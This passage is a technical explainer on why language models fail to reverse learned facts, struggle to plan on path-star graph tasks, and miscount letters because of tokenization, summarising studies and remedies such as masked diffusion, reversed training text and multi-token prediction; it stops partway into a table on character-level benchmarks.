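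Training a very simple model on the text "A B" does not help it predict A after B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves this for a model with one layer, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with only two tokens. The model is a table with a column for each input token, and each column holds a score for every token that might come next. All scores start at zero. Training on "A B" raises B's score in column A until the model predicts B after A almost with certainty. The scores in column B stay at zero, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of A after B stays at 1 in 50,000 however long the training lasts.

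The forward probabilities contain the information needed for the reverse answer. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common composers, and the model gives the title a probability of 0.9 after Uriah Hawthorne's name and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Hawthorne composed the piece is 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 90%. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could find him by trying every name. But the model has to produce the name directly, and the loss on the forward sentence doesn't train it to do that.

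### Thirty invented celebrities at a time

Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training an already trained model further on new text. They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, so the facts could not have appeared in the original training data. Thirty facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the questions used new ones. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

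| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Hu and Levy showed for grammar that a model's probabilities can reveal knowledge that its answers do not. Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. They fine-tuned 12 models of four sizes and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any model, and in 11 the random name was slightly more probable on average. The wrong answers therefore do not seem to have masked any knowledge of the correct name.

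The training data also included 30 other facts, each stated in both orders in separate documents. A model could have learned from these that a fact stated in one order tends to appear in the other, as it does in ordinary text. Including these facts made no difference, and neither did using a larger dataset, other training settings or Llama, Meta's family of open models.

A related experiment used instructions instead of facts. Llama models learned either from instructions like "Answer this question with this answer" or from ones like "Give this answer when you see this question". Both kinds contain the same information, but only the first puts the question before the answer, as the test does. Accuracy on new questions was above 80% after training on the first kind and below 7% after the second.

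The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues included three worked examples and asked for the statement in the other order. Three sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.67% in the other. So a weakness in logic cannot explain the failure, which is in retrieving what the model learned during training.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents is not much like the original training on trillions of words, so the failure might be specific to fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues discuss two other studies that weaken this objection. One trained models from scratch on invented biographies and found the same failure. The other estimated how strongly individual training examples affected the predictions of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed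 ones.

### Celebrities and their parents

To see whether the effect matters for real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. GPT-4 named the celebrity in 33% of these pairs when it was given the parent and asked for a child.

These two percentages have different denominators, although people often quote them side by side. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the fair comparison is with 100%. A pair also counted as a success if any one of ten attempts was correct. Averaged over attempts, the figure was 28%.

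The result is less conclusive than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the orders in which GPT-4's training text stated these facts. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Llama base models, which had no such training.

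The earlier findings on likely text lead to opposite predictions here. "Tom Cruise" is a far more common phrase than his mother's name, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so sensitivity to output probability should make the child easier to name than the parent. But a question about an obscure person is an unusual input, and GPT-4 was much worse at recalling birthdays for people whom web text rarely mentions. Unusual inputs may also explain some of the gap between naming parents and naming children.

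### Predicting in every order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The chain rule can break up the probability of a text in any order. For two tokens,

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

The tokens of a three-token text can be predicted one at a time in 6 different orders, and those of a ten-token text in over 3.6 million. Multiplying the true probability of each token, given the ones already predicted, produces the same result in every order. A trained network only approximates those probabilities, and it may do so well in the order it trained on and badly in the others. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse. It would affect more than simple reversals. For example, a model that has read a database of footballers, with each entry starting with the player's name, may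 struggle to name a player of a given nationality and position.

The proposed remedy is to train on all the orders. In practice, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. BERT, a model from 2018, learned similarly but with a fixed share of about 15%. The difference matters for long names. At a fixed 15%, all four tokens of a four-token name are hidden together about one time in 2,000, compared with one time in five if the share varies evenly between 0 and 100%.

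The table compares next-token training with training at all shares. The scores are percentages of exact answers.

| Facts | Next-token, forward | Next-token, backward | All shares, forward | All shares, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of made-up codes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Names and birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Facts from Wikipedia articles | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

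Training at a fixed share removed the asymmetry on the made-up codes, but accuracy was only 21% forward and 22% backward. Kitouni and colleagues used a different architecture for each kind of training, which could have affected the comparison. But they report consistent results when they used a single architecture throughout, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the objective matters.

The benefit of training with varying shares of the text hidden shrank as the material became more realistic. On Wikipedia facts, the model still answered backward questions better than one trained on next-token prediction, but it answered forward questions worse and got most questions wrong in both directions. Predicting from arbitrary fragments is also a harder task, and backward accuracy on the biographies kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

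### Reversing the text

Another remedy keeps next-token prediction and changes the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each document twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing the Hawthorne sentence word by word gives "Melodies Abyssal composed Hawthorne Uriah". The title now precedes the name, but the words within each are also reversed. A program can avoid this by finding names and keeping their words in order, which gives "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". It can also cut the text into random chunks and reverse only their order.

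Golovneva and colleagues tested these methods on invented pairs whose names were two, three or five words long. The table gives the percentage of correct reverse answers.

| Training text | Two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus reversed words | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus chunks of up to three words | 100 | 100 | 79.2 |
| Plus reversed text with names intact | 100 | 100 | 100 |

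These models used the standard training objective throughout, and rearranging the text in the right way was enough to take them from 0 to 100%. Kitouni and colleagues also found that reversing individual tokens didn't help with names of more than one token.

Training on reversed text, one remedy, can also teach a model to treat one-way relationships as mutual. "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne" is false when read as ordinary English, and "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on reversed relationships without marking them as reversed, it wrongly treated the relationship as mutual in 44% of cases. Simple markers around the reversed text reduced this to zero.

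The gains were small with real facts. Golovneva and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on general text and asked for the celebrity children of named parents. Reversing the training text while keeping some names intact raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6%, or from 3.9% to 10.4% if the model had ten attempts. Both models used the same amount of computation. Models this small answered few questions about these families correctly in either direction, so the low scores do not show that the method would fail in a larger model.

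In the biography tests, a model trained with names intact produced an invented person's full name 99% of the time when given six facts about them, but almost never when given only the birth date. The name comes after all the other facts in the reversed biography, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together. Kitouni and colleagues got 68% on birth dates, though with a smaller set of people, which suggests that practice with many different subsets of the facts helps a model name someone from the birth date alone.

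### Language models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models are language models trained to predict masked tokens, with the masked share of the text varying from almost none to all. They generate text by starting with every token masked and filling them in over several rounds, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. The best-known early example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025).

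For each training text, the program picks a share r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The loss is

L = −E[(1/r) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and E is the average over texts, shares and choices of what to hide. Dividing by r makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when r is low. This loss is never lower, on average, than minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, so reducing it pushes that probability up. To write, LLaDA starts with every token of the reply hidden and predicts them all at once. It then hides some of its predictions again, usually the ones it gave the lowest probability, and repeats the process with the rest in view.

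Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. The models had to give the next line or the previous one, without extra training.

| Model | Next line (%) | Previous line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA was much more balanced, but mostly because it was worse at giving the next line. Its lead over Qwen on previous lines was about 22 poems, which could be chance. The three models also learned from different data, and Qwen had seen nearly eight times as much text. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that left-to-right training produces an imbalance than that diffusion models recall more.

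### Objective, architecture or data

Filling in the blank in "____ composed Abyssal Melodies" trains the model to predict Uriah Hawthorne from his work, a prediction that the next-token loss doesn't include. Jeon and colleagues point out that this only partly explains why filling in blanks should help. The title is to the right of the blank in the training sentence but to the left in a question such as "Abyssal Melodies was composed by ____", and the objective doesn't guarantee that what the model learned for one position will work for the other.

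They argue that the architecture makes the connection. In their one-layer model, one set of numbers records how strongly the title is evidence for the name, and another determines how much attention the model gives the title when filling in the blank. With the position encodings now common in language models, only the attention depends on where the title is. The evidence stays the same, so the model can reuse it when the order is reversed.

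To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models to fill in blanks and varied only how they encoded position. For ten-token texts, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an older method that adds position to the token itself, 43.1% with the rotary encoding that most current models use, and 99.8% with a third method that only adjusts attention for distance. An ordinary next-token model scored 0%. So even in this simple setting, the fill-in-the-blank objective was not enough on its own for reliable reverse recall.

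Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the other half of the explanation by training models to fill in blanks without ever hiding the entity that the reverse question would ask for. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test, compared with between 60% and 100% under normal masking.

They also gave an ordinary left-to-right model the same kind of practice by changing its training text. Each example contained the sentence with a blank, followed by the complete sentence, and only the complete sentence counted towards the loss. The model therefore had to predict the name with the title already in its context. Google's Gemma-3 4B improved from roughly 0% to 45% on invented celebrities, but scored only 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models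 via Identity Bridge* (2026) goes further, claiming that a suitable addition to the training data can overcome the curse in a single-layer left-to-right model.

Experiments on existing models are consistent with this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which had learned partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a different objective raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

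The cause is therefore best described as a combination of the training objective and the training text. Left-to-right prediction trains a model on a fact only in the direction the text states it, and many texts state rare facts in only one direction. Changing either the objective or the text can provide practice in the other direction, while the architecture affects how far that practice carries over when the words are rearranged.

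None of these remedies clearly gives a model a single fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states of their repaired models and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart, much as two separate facts would be. A simple classifier also found no consistent step from one to the other, but it could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection may exist. Still, the results suggest that the models learned to answer the reversed question by storing a second association.

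### Newer models

Newer left-to-right models still show the effect. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several open models, including the reasoning model Qwen-3.5 4B, on facts in one order. Qwen scored 100% forward and 0% in reverse on facts about named entities. On celebrities and their parents, it scored at least 99% forward and at most 3% in reverse. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on the two reverse celebrity tests, scoring 15.9% and 6.9%. The two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, scored between 43.7% and 54% on those tests.

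Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left the reasoning model little room to reason. With more space, it might have listed the people it had learned about and checked each one, which is roughly the search that Bayes' rule describes. The models were also small and trained on a narrow set of new facts. The largest systems of 2026 are trained on far more text, which is more likely to contain a given fact in both orders, so the near-zero scores don't estimate how often those systems fail. Looking a fact up also helps, because it puts the fact in the prompt, where even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse it.

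### People going backwards

People also recall some things better in one direction. Few people can say the alphabet backwards as fast as forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found lists harder to recall in reverse. In one, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward but not forward recall, which suggests that people may use different mechanisms for the two. Small children understand many more words than they say, so they also get from a word to its meaning more often than the reverse, although saying a word requires control of the mouth as well as memory.

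Some of the models' mistakes look like human ones. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the American anthem. It gave the line about the rockets' red glare, which is one line too early. Many Americans would have to sing the verse from the beginning to be sure, and a model can similarly write the verse out before answering.

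Models resemble people much less when recalling single facts. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was, even if they have never heard the fact in that order. They might take longer to recall the name, but they wouldn't have to guess. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models did no better than guessing, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark. They mention research in which other primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned, so the ability may be less basic than it seems to us.

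Berglund and colleagues did not give their own tests to people. Thirty invented celebrities are a lot to memorise, and a volunteer who had studied them name first would probably make some mistakes when asked about the descriptions. The questions about real celebrities might be hard for people too. A film fan who could name Tom Cruise's mother might not recognise her name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in a list of strangers' names.

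## Planning ahead when trained one token at a time

A model trained on text that names a composer before the piece may be unable to name the composer when given the piece. Training on text in one order might also cause trouble when the beginning of an answer depends on its end, as when a crime writer plants a clue in the first chapter for a solution in the last. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the common complaint that next-token models can't plan mixes up two problems. One is that small mistakes may add up as the model writes, until the answer is wrong. The other is that teacher forcing, which reveals the true preceding tokens during training, may prevent the model from learning to plan. Checking the model's work could fix accumulating mistakes, but it can't make up for a failure to learn to plan.

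### Errors that add up

Suppose that a model has a probability ε of choosing a wrong token at each step, as long as everything before it is right. The probability that an answer of L tokens contains no wrong token is then

P(no error) = (1 − ε)^L

With ε = 0.01 and L = 200, this is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the probability of an error in the answer is about 0.87. An error becomes more likely than not at 69 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute versions of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and to older research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert.

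The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that long answers will be wrong holds only if there is one right answer and the model can't recover from a mistake. Multiplication problems meet the first condition, but there are many good ways to write a thank-you letter. If a model corrected 95% of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors would fall from 1% to 0.05% per token, and a 200-token answer would be wrong about 10% of the time instead of 87%. A 2,000-token answer would still be wrong about 63% of the time, so recovery at a fixed rate only postpones the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check each step and make the model go back when it makes a mistake. This would work if the model can usually produce the right next step and only sometimes fails to.

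In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks where one early mistake can make the result wrong, including long multiplication. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3, carries the 6, and adds it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 343. A wrong carry makes the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems, which had up to five digits in each number.

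This fall is steeper than the formula suggests. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25. If the chance of error were the same for each product, GPT-4's 59% accuracy on the smaller problems would imply about 23% on the larger ones. This estimate is rough because it treats the additions and carries as part of the products, but it suggests that each step became less reliable on larger problems.

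Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on the written steps as well as the answers produced the same pattern. Continuing one training run far past the point where accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, didn't help with larger problems either. The sharp drop outside the training sizes is better explained by the model never having learned a general method than by a small, steady error rate, which would have made accuracy decline gradually with size.

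The partly correct answers support this explanation. The last digit of 347 × 658 depends only on 7 × 8, so a model can learn to get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues found that the models had learned such patterns, which also exist for the first digits. They also argue theoretically that errors can accumulate exponentially in abstract multi-step tasks, and this may well happen in long calculations. But if errors simply accumulated in an answer written from left to right, the last digit would be the least reliable, so the multiplication results are stronger evidence of shortcuts than of accumulation. The results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems.

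### A graph with one decision

To test whether training itself can fail, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that requires looking ahead but is otherwise very easy. In a path-star graph, several paths lead away from one starting point and never meet again. A small example has two paths:

- 17 → 5 → 32 → 8
- 17 → 21 → 40 → 13

The numbers are arbitrary labels. The model receives the connections in random order, such as "32→8, 17→21, 5→32, 40→13, 17→5, 21→40", along with the start, 17, and the goal, 13. It has to write out the path 17, 21, 40, 13. The only decision is whether to go from 17 to 5 or to 21. A person can settle it by working backwards from the goal, since only 40 leads to 13 and only 21 leads to 40.

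During training, the model sees the correct answer so far each time it predicts a token.

| Answer revealed so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | Copy the start from the question |
| 17 | 21 | Trace the path back from 13 |
| 17, 21 | 40 | Find the connection that begins with 21 |
| 17, 21, 40 | 13 | Copy the goal from the question |

Once the model has 21 as a point on the path, it can find 40 with a single lookup, without using the goal. On a longer path, it can find nearly every point this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to his trainer's unintended cues.

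The model learns the cheat easily, and its loss on the later points soon falls to almost zero. Those points then stop contributing to training, although together they give the route that the model should have traced backwards. Only the choice between 5 and 21 still produces a loss.

That choice is hard to learn from its own loss because the model must combine several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. Suppose a path requires five steps and the model could try any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 100,000 possible combinations works, and getting four steps right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the choice therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps.

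In each experiment, they trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs with the same number and length of paths. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, got entirely right.

| Paths | Points per path | Guessing | Standard training | Reversed answers | No answer revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
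| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With d paths, models given standard training scored close to 1/d, the accuracy of choosing a path at random. Except with 20 paths, the models learned the training examples well, so their low accuracy was not due to a failure to train. A small transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, also did no better than chance.

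Reversing the answers removed the difficulty, much as reversed text helped models recall facts. The model then writes 13, 40, 21, 17 and can find each point with one lookup. The other successful method replaced the revealed answer with a repeated placeholder, so the model had to predict every point from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first, which suggests that it discovered the backward route without being shown it. But the training examples were harder to learn without the revealed answers. GPT-2 Large failed on the two hardest graphs in the table, the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest, and Mamba failed on all of them.

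Accumulating errors can't explain why standard training fails. When the researchers gave the models a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led to the wrong goal. The exception was again the graph with 20 paths. In a separate test on paths as long as 40 points, a model that couldn't choose the right route made very few mistakes once it was given the correct first step.

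We would normally expect a person who can follow any path this reliably to be able to find the one that ends at 13. The models could follow paths but couldn't find that one, although Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task to produce this mismatch.

### Why the models fail and what helps

Choosing the first step is hard to learn even without the cheat to distract the model. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step after the start, it scored 50.2% with two paths and 18.9% with five, still no better than guessing. The cheat does harm by letting the model predict the rest of the answer without planning, which removes a training signal that might have helped it learn the first step.

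Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced both failures and then looked for ways to make the task easier. The task is hard partly because an ordinary language model can use only what comes earlier in the text. In the example, "40→13" comes before "21→40", but another list could reverse them, so the model has to learn to join the connections in either order. When Frydenlund kept each path's connections together and put the question before the graph, small models learned the task in all 11 attempts at each graph size, from two paths to five.

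However, this version allows a simpler shortcut. If every path has the same length and its connections are in order, the right first step is always a fixed number of places before the goal, so a model can find it by counting back without following the path. Models that can use text in both directions, like those that fill in blanks, provided more convincing evidence. A larger model of this kind solved the shuffled task in nearly every attempt when its training included the same graph with different goals. Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary left-to-right model can represent a solution, so its failure must come from how it learns.

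*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that left-to-right models can also learn the shuffled task. Standard training still failed on graphs of only nine points, even with 100 million freshly generated examples, but several changes made the task learnable.

| Change to training | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| Hide some of the revealed answer | With 21 hidden, the model must find 40 by looking back from 13 |
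| Sometimes ask for a point partway along | Reaching 40 requires one step back, and reaching 13 requires two |
| Vary the length of the paths | Short paths provide practice for longer ones |
| Train on branching trees | Each branch poses a smaller version of the same choice |
| Predict all the remaining points | After 17, the model must already favour 21, 40 and 13 over 5, 32 and 8 |

According to Frydenlund, these changes all let the model practise parts of the problem. A model that has learned to go back one step can build on that skill to go back two. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available. For instance, when the path goes only as far as 40, the model can still look up 40 from 21. The cheat alone therefore doesn't make the task impossible to learn.

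Frydenlund further argues that the hard part is reconstructing a path from its shuffled connections, and that planning contributes little to the difficulty. In one experiment, the models had to list the first and last points of every path in pairs before answering the question. This requires following each path but not choosing between them. The models learned to find and sort all the first points and all the last points, but they usually couldn't match each first point with its last point, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 attempts.

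This is a good reason to doubt that the path-star task measures planning in general. But reconstruction and planning may not be as separate as Frydenlund suggests, since much of planning is finding the steps that lead to a goal. The successful changes worked only on small graphs, with two to five paths, and became less reliable as the graphs grew. Their success disproves the claim that left-to-right models can't learn the task from next-token training, but it doesn't show how models could learn it on larger graphs.

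Theory supports the emphasis on intermediate steps. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider a learner that must work out an unknown rule for producing the next token. The rule is applied T times to reach an answer. If the training examples show every intermediate token, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If they show only the final token, the number may grow with T, but at most in proportion to it. Both results assume that the possible rules have limited complexity, in a technical sense.

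The path-star answer contains every step, but in the wrong order to help with the decision. A useful demonstration would put 13, 40 and 21 before the first step. Hanneke and colleagues also count only examples, not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A learner could have enough data to identify the right rule and still take far too long to find it, which is how Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure.

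### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects fiction. In their example, the hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent who was secretly helping. A writer must plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the betrayal first, so it can predict much of the revelation from the preceding text and may never learn that the betrayal depended on the planned revelation. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrived explanations for them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text or in very large models.

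A toy graph is enough to show that plentiful data and a suitable architecture do not guarantee that next-token training will find an easy solution. It can't show how often training fails this way in practice, and the graph differs from ordinary text in important ways. Its labels have no meaning, every example in an experiment has the same shape, and only the first step reveals whether the model has planned. A novel with a double agent usually contains many smaller hints, and a model that represents the character as a possible double agent will predict them slightly better. Books also contain plans of many lengths, from a joke with its punchline in the next sentence to a mystery that lasts 400 pages. Text may therefore provide the practice with smaller problems that made Frydenlund's graphs learnable, although this is also a conjecture.

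A different version of the task shows that next-token training can teach some lookahead. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise one very large path-star graph instead of reading a new one each time. The models learned which points were directly connected and were trained to find the paths to 75% of the goals. They then had to find the first step towards the remaining goals, whose full paths they had never seen.

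The models did this with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 points. They succeeded even when their only path-finding practice was predicting the first step, which GPT-2 Large couldn't learn to do when the graph was in the prompt. Some paths were ten steps long. For the large graphs, the models had to be trained on each connection in both directions because of the reversal curse.

The way the models stored the graph seems to explain this. A network represents each point as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that points on the same path ended up close together, even when training covered only direct connections. A model could so choose the neighbour of the start that was closest to the goal, without tracing the path back step by step. Similarly, someone who knows a city well can set off towards the station before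 working out which streets to take.

Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. The models chose a first step because of where it led, which the earlier models could not do. But they did so in a graph they had memorised, and finding a route through an unfamiliar graph requires a method that doesn't rely on memorisation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also note that their evidence is limited to symbolic tasks, and they cannot fully explain why the useful arrangement develops when a plain table of connections would fit the data just as well.

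A 2025 Anthropic study gives more direct evidence from a large language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers examined the model's internal activity while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model often represented words that could end it with a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or substituted another, the model tended to write a different line that led naturally to the new ending.

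This shows that a model that writes one token at a time can choose a later word and prepare for it. Training might reward this in verse because a poet who intends to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to suit, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict several of those words better. In a path-star graph, anticipating the goal helps predict only one token. The plan covered a single line, so the study does not show whether the skill extends to the plot of a novel. Claude had also been through post-training, so it is unclear how much of the skill came from next-token prediction.

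### Predicting several tokens at once

If looking only one token ahead discourages planning, training a model to look further might encourage it. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave models several outputs, each of which predicted a different future token from the same preceding text. For n tokens, the loss is

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ ln P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ)

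where i runs from 1 to n. In the small graph, a model with n = 2 that has seen only the first 17 of the answer must predict both 21 and 40. It can't look up 40 from 21, because 21 is still hidden. After training, the model can ignore the extra outputs and write one token at a time as usual.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on computer code. The largest solved 17% more problems than a comparable next-token model on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 12% more on HumanEval, a similar test. Small models did worse than their next-token counterparts. The table shows the percentage of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt after training on 200 billion tokens.

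| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

All these models had the same number of parameters, so the extra outputs took some capacity from the rest of the network. Predicting four tokens at a time worked best on both tests, but the advantage shrank with more training. After training on a trillion tokens in total, over four passes through the data, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 40.7% to 43.1% and made almost no difference on HumanEval.

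Results on ordinary language were less encouraging. Predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Both improved summaries, though by less when the models had trained on more text. On school mathematics problems, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion, and predicting four was worse at both points. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model generates text, and think that larger models might benefit more.

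The gains in code may have little to do with the kind of planning a novelist does. Four tokens often don't reach the end of a line of code. The largest improvement came from models that read single bytes, which are usually single characters in code. Predicting eight bytes instead of one raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, but eight bytes are only about three ordinary tokens. This suggests that the method mainly stops a model from concentrating on very local patterns, such as how to finish a word it has begun.

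Planning further ahead may matter more when a task has many acceptable answers. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks as abstract versions of creative work. Some required finding new connections in a network of facts, as wordplay does, and others required constructing new patterns, as setting a maths problem does. They report that next-token training led models to memorise too much and look ahead too little, while diffusion models and models trained to predict the whole answer without seeing any of it produced more varied and original results.

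These are also toy tasks, and producing a new pattern in an artificial network is much simpler than writing a good joke. But they raise the possibility that a model may write correct and fluent answers while drawing too heavily on ones it has already seen, a problem that tests with one right answer can't detect. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that they could get more variety by adding random noise to the input, without changing how many tokens the model predicts. This worked about as well as the usual method of choosing each output token partly at random, and sometimes better.

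## Letters, images and what text leaves out

The graph models failed even though their input contained everything they needed to find the path. But a model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" partly because its input doesn't contain the letters. Some explanations of unhumanlike mistakes therefore focus on the form in which text and pictures enter a model, or on things people never write down. Changing the training objective would not necessarily fix either problem.

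### How a word reaches the model

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to divide text into tokens. Developers start with single characters, find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and make that pair a new token. They repeat this, joining tokens into longer ones, until the vocabulary is as large as they want. Common words usually become single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The table shows one way that "strawberry" might be split, with invented token numbers.

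| Token | Number the model receives | Times "r" occurs |
|---|---|---|
| str | 4012 | 1 |
| aw | 388 | 0 |
| berry | 17260 | 2 |

The model receives only the numbers, and nothing about 17260 indicates that it stands for five letters or that two of them are r's. To count the r's, the model must have learned the spelling of each token during training, and then it must add 1, 0 and 2. Someone reading the word can see its letters, so a fairer comparison is with someone who hears the word and has to remember how to spell it.

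Models do learn a lot about spelling. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, with spaces between the letters so that it had to write them separately. It got 99.9% right, and its only mistake was spelling "backend" as "beckend". GPT-3.5 scored 99.8%, if hyphens are accepted in place of spaces. Yet *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 consistently made mistakes when counting letters in words of 3 to 10 characters. GPT-4 had evidently learned the spellings, at least for common words, but did not use them reliably when a question required them indirectly.

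### Whether tokens are to blame

*Counting Ability* argues that tokens are a barrier even for a model that can count perfectly. If the model hasn't learned how many r's are in "str", its total will be wrong. Judging by the spelling test, models have probably learned at least something about how common tokens are spelled, but a model that can spell a token when asked may still fail to recall the spelling while counting.

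*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested the idea by splitting the word in question into single-letter tokens and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models did about as well as before, or worse. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the models can count and only need to see the letters. But these models had learned from text in which common words are almost never split into single letters, so the new input was also unfamiliar. Training a model on single characters from the start would be a fairer test.

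The largest of these studies, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), asked seven models four kinds of question about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of text.

| Question | Example and answer | GPT-4o (%) | Average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
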